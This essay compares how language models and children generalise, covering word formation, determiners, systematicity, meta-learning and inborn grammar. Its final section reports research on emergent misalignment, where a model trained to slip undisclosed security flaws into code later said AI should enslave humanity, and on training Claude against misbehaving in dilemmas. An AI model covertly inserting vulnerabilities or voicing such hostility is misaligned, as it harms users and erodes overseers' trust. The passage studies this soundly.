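To test whether a language model forms new words by rule or by analogy, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", but those ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings and recorded which noun GPT-J, a model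 whose training text is public, rated as more probable. They compared the results with those of two simpler programs that had learned from the same text, one by working out rules and the other by storing words and comparing each new word with them.

For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule-based program chose "pepulativity", because most similar adjectives take "-ity". GPT-J chose "pepulativeness". So did the resemblance program when it counted every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

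For adjectives ending in "-ous", this version of the resemblance program agreed with GPT-J 70 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the best rule-based version. For "-ive" the figures were 69 and 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from real words. GPT-J's confidence in nouns such as "selfishness" was higher for common nouns than for rare ones, even with the most regular endings. If it formed these nouns by a rule, its confidence should be the same for both.

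People also seem to rely on resemblance in this part of English, but they count differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The table shows how often each program agreed with the majority. Guessing would match the majority about 50 per cent of the time.

| Adjective ending | Resemblance, counting each word once | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
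|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 50% | 40% |

People treat "manipulativeness" as one example of a noun ending in "-ness", however often they have met it. The language models gave more weight to more frequent words, possibly because every occurrence of a word adds to the loss during training. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-J but agreed with people less on the variable endings, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily generalise more like people do.

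None of this suggests that teaching explains the difference. Parents don't tell children when to use "-ness", and correcting a few of the model's nouns would not change how it counts examples.

### Different routes to "a" and "the"

Two learners can also end up with similar habits after starting very differently. In *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues compared four children, followed from the age of 18 months, with a small language model, Pythia-70m. The children often left out "a" and "the" at first, as in "It has book inside it". When they began using these words, they favoured "a". The model started with "the" and never left out either word where one was needed. The children and the model both ended up using "a" and "the" about equally often.

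"The" is roughly twice as common as "a" in English, which may explain why the model started with "the". Children may find "the" harder because "the ball" makes sense only if the listener can tell which ball the speaker means. In a 2018 experiment by Youjung Choi and colleagues, 19-month-olds seemed to understand this and 14-month-olds did not.

The contrast is partly due to the method. The researchers had the model always write its most probable token, so it could never write "a" if "the" was even slightly more probable. Its earliest replies were also hardly language. It repeated a parent's remark and then wrote "and the the the the". By then it had trained on about 270 million tokens, roughly twice as much language as a 13-year-old has heard.

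A more recent comparison suggests that people and models still generalise differently. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested whether people and models could work out where meaningless words go in a sentence from the form of other sentences alone. The models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones, and people showed a clearly different pattern. The task is unlike ordinary conversation, though, in which a child usually has some idea what people are talking about.

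### New combinations of known parts

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain this fact about people, which they called systematicity. If a mind stores "introduced" and the three names as separate parts, it can put the names in any order. A network might instead represent each sentence as a whole, so handling one sentence wouldn't guarantee that it could handle the other.

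*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains the argument with a language that has only four sentences. A speaker could memorise all four and never make a mistake, but the memorised list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. A network could therefore pass every test and still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question unanswered.

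Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a network on the same invented language. Some of its words stand for colours, and others are instructions for arranging them. A simplified version looks like this:

| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| dax blicket lug | red blue red |
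| lug kiki dax | red blue |
| zup kiki dax fep | ? |

"Fep" means "three times", and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so the answer is "red red red yellow", even though "zup" has appeared only by itself.

In one experiment, 25 adults saw 14 examples and then worked out ten new phrases. They got 80.7 per cent right, and 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving each word exactly one colour.

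Lake and Baroni's network was an ordinary transformer, but it was trained on a long series of similar languages. Each training round had new words and rules, so memorising the previous round's answers would not help. The network received the examples and the question together and produced an answer, and then the training software adjusted its weights. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The weights stayed fixed during the final test, so the network had to learn the new language from its input alone, as a chatbot learns a new word from a prompt.

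The network got 82.4 per cent right, almost the same as people. The match was so close partly because Lake and Baroni wanted to imitate human mistakes as well as correct answers, so they included wrong answers in the practice rounds at about the rate people gave them. When the best version of the network gave its most probable answer each time, it got everything right.

Other research supports the idea that a network can learn to combine things through training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that was trained on a range of tasks and could then handle pairings of colours and animals that were not in its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

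Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network was much less reliable when they changed the rules slightly. Instructions in its practice languages could produce at most eight colours, so it could have practised "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The network had trouble with rules just outside this practice range and was inconsistent even on many within it. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) concludes that the method doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour, even for the kinds of rules the network practised. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) adds that the test doesn't require the network to work out the rules explicitly.

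These criticisms concern a small network built for one experiment, so they are weak evidence about today's chatbots. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reported that large language models still did poorly on tests of systematic generalisation. Models have improved a lot since then, and some now produce important new results in mathematics, which is hard to do without combining known ideas in new ways. They could still fail on combinations that people find easy.

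The adults in the experiment needed no practice languages, although they had decades of experience with a real language. The network received the correct answer after nearly every practice question, which engineers call labelling. This made the network far more systematic, but mostly within the range of what it had practised.

### A better starting point instead of a teacher

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) built assumptions about what languages are like into a neural network, then trained it on sentences from a language, without a teacher.

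McCoy and Griffiths started with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One example is AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, made by repeating AB. English has similar patterns. If A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase, the rule produces "under the vase on the table in the library". They wrote a program that builds such languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating one. The program produces simple languages more often than complicated ones. This tendency is a prior, like a child's expectation that a new word means "dog" and not "Dalmatian".

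To transfer these expectations to a network, they repeated the following steps 25,000 times:

1. The program produces a new language.
2. A copy of the network learns from some of its strings by predicting the next symbol.
3. The researchers measure the copy's loss on other strings from the same language.
4. They adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better, and throw the old copy away.

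Let θ stand for the original weights. In its simplest form, with one step of learning, the method is:

θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ)

new θ = θ − β∇L₂(θ′)

L₁ is the loss on the strings the copy learns from, and L₂ is the loss on the other strings. ∇ is the direction in which changing the original weights raises a loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The numbers α and β set the step sizes. The second line moves the original weights in the direction that would have made the copy better after learning. This makes the network quick to learn many languages, rather than good at one, as ordinary training would.

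McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 formal languages. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as a program that searches directly for the rule behind a language. The network with the better starting weights needed only slightly more than the program. It took at most five minutes per language, while the program sometimes took a week.

The benefit was much smaller in English. Both networks trained on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 19.66 for the prepared network and 19.75 for the ordinary one. The prepared network also did slightly better on minimal pairs, mostly because it was better at long sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

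The preparation helped more when there was less text to learn from. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that a small network trained on about 270,000 words had a perplexity of 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it.

### What the network was born with

Critics accept that the starting weights helped but dispute what they contained. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) prepared some networks on a mixture that favoured simple languages and others on one that favoured more complicated languages. Both groups did equally well, although a learned bias towards simplicity should have given the first group an advantage. Preparing a network on a single language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, if that language required a useful skill such as counting. The benefit disappeared in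 a type of network that can't easily learn to count. Goodale and colleagues conclude that preparation gives networks useful mechanisms, such as a way to count, rather than expectations about which languages are likely.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) doubt that the prepared network had learned the rules of the formal languages. In one of these languages, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They trained the network on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As. It got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings, but it could tell where a string should end only up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit to just 45. A person who had noticed the rule could apply it to strings of any length, given enough patience.

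McCoy and Griffiths had also stopped the training early, after six to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let the training continue, the network became worse at predicting new strings because it was memorising the ones it had been trained on. Another comment on the paper, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English.

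Even with these limits, the experiment weakens the argument from guided learning. The two networks had the same design, were trained on the same examples and got no correction, but one learned formal languages from far fewer examples because it started with better weights. A learner that needs fewer examples or generalises better therefore hasn't necessarily had a better teacher, and children may also start with something useful.

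McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that children acquire their expectations in this way, and the experiment can't show it. In people, the preparation would have had to come from evolution. The small gain in English also leaves most of the gap between children and models unexplained.

### The debate about inborn grammar

Nativists share Chomsky's view that grammar is inborn, while many of their opponents support usage-based theories. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out the nativists' main argument, the poverty of the stimulus, in *Bigger is not always better*. What a child hears is compatible with many grammars, most of them wrong, yet children quickly arrive at the right one. Because the sentences alone don't identify the right grammar, nativists conclude that something in the child must do so.

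In an example from McCoy and Griffiths, English speakers can turn "The judge and the spy will visit the banker" into "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" but can't turn "The judge will visit the spy and the banker" into "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" Children rarely hear anything that would teach them this restriction, and parents hardly ever get the chance to correct a child for breaking it, yet English speakers reliably learn it.

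Usage-based theories, associated with Michael Tomasello and Adele Goldberg among others, explain language learning by general abilities such as memory, spotting patterns and understanding what other people intend. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Validate Usage-Based Theories of Grammar Acquisition?* describes two of the theories' main ideas, that children need no inborn biases specific to language and that what they learn stays close to what they hear. Supporters can point to a 1996 experiment by Jenny Saffran and colleagues, in which eight-month-olds listened to an unbroken stream of invented words for two minutes and could then pick out the words from how often one syllable followed another.

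The two sides agree that children start with some abilities but disagree about whether any of these are specifically for grammar. McCoy and Griffiths's experiment doesn't favour either side, because repeating or joining pieces could be part of an inborn grammar or a general way of handling sequences.

Language models can provide only limited evidence about whether knowledge of grammar is inborn. Wilcox and colleagues argue that if a model with no built-in knowledge of language learns a point of grammar from the sentences a child would hear, then those sentences contain enough information to learn it. That would undermine a claim that the point must be inborn, but it wouldn't prove that children learn it the same way. A model's failure proves even less, since the model may lack some general ability that children have.

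The amount of training text matters when comparing how children and models handle new cases. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen thousands of examples of a construction that a child never hears, and perhaps some linguistics textbooks that explain it. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on language models and linguistics, therefore recommends experiments with models trained on about as much language as people get. The BabyLM models, which are trained on roughly that amount, haven't yet settled how well models generalize.

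McCoy and Griffiths suggest a more direct test, in which researchers could give each network a different starting point that linguists have proposed, train all the networks on the same speech to children, and see which one learns most like a child. To represent the usage-based view, one network could start with only general abilities.

On either theory, correction explains little of how children generalise in grammar, though usage-based theories leave more room for help from conversation.

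### Conduct in new situations

People and developers do deliberately teach good behaviour. Two experiments show that whether training a model on chosen examples makes it behave better in new situations depends on which examples are chosen.

In the first, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

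They called the result emergent misalignment. When the examples contained the same insecure code but the user asked for it for a computer security class, the trained model almost never gave hostile answers to the unrelated questions. The class gave a helpful assistant a good reason to write the code. As with the three Dalmatians, what the learner took from the examples depended on why someone would have produced them.

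Hinton's remark that a model must be able to adopt any personality suggests one plausible explanation. Someone who secretly hands over dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training a model on such examples may make it more likely to write as an untrustworthy character. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that fit this explanation. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

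Betley's examples were supervision in the sense that they were labelled. The model generalised something bad from them, but it did so very widely, so the complaint that models fail to carry lessons over to new cases doesn't apply here.

In the second experiment, Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training older versions of Claude to behave well (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). They tested each model on fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved scores on that test, but not on separate checks of the model's conduct.

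Training on quite different material worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to act and why.

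The model trained on cases like the test could do well by learning what to do in that kind of story. Good advice has to address what is at stake for the people involved, which can also matter in situations that look different. The reasons may not have been the only cause of the benefit, because the advice also differed from the test in its subject and in the model's role. It is still encouraging that the benefit lasted, though the evidence comes from older models.

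The narrow improvement resembles that of small models that wrote better sentences after getting feedback on their writing but did no better on minimal pairs. Learning a lesson too narrowly is also common in children. A boy whose parents have told him only that he mustn't say a particular word at dinner may say it at his grandmother's, or use a worse word instead. If he understands that the word hurts people, he has a reason not to say it in either place.

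Three models had plenty of supervision, with different results. It spread bad behaviour in Betley's model, taught the Claude trained on test-like cases little beyond the test, and led the Claude trained to give advice to behave better in situations its training hadn't covered. More guidance will therefore help a model in new situations only if the guidance teaches something that still holds there.
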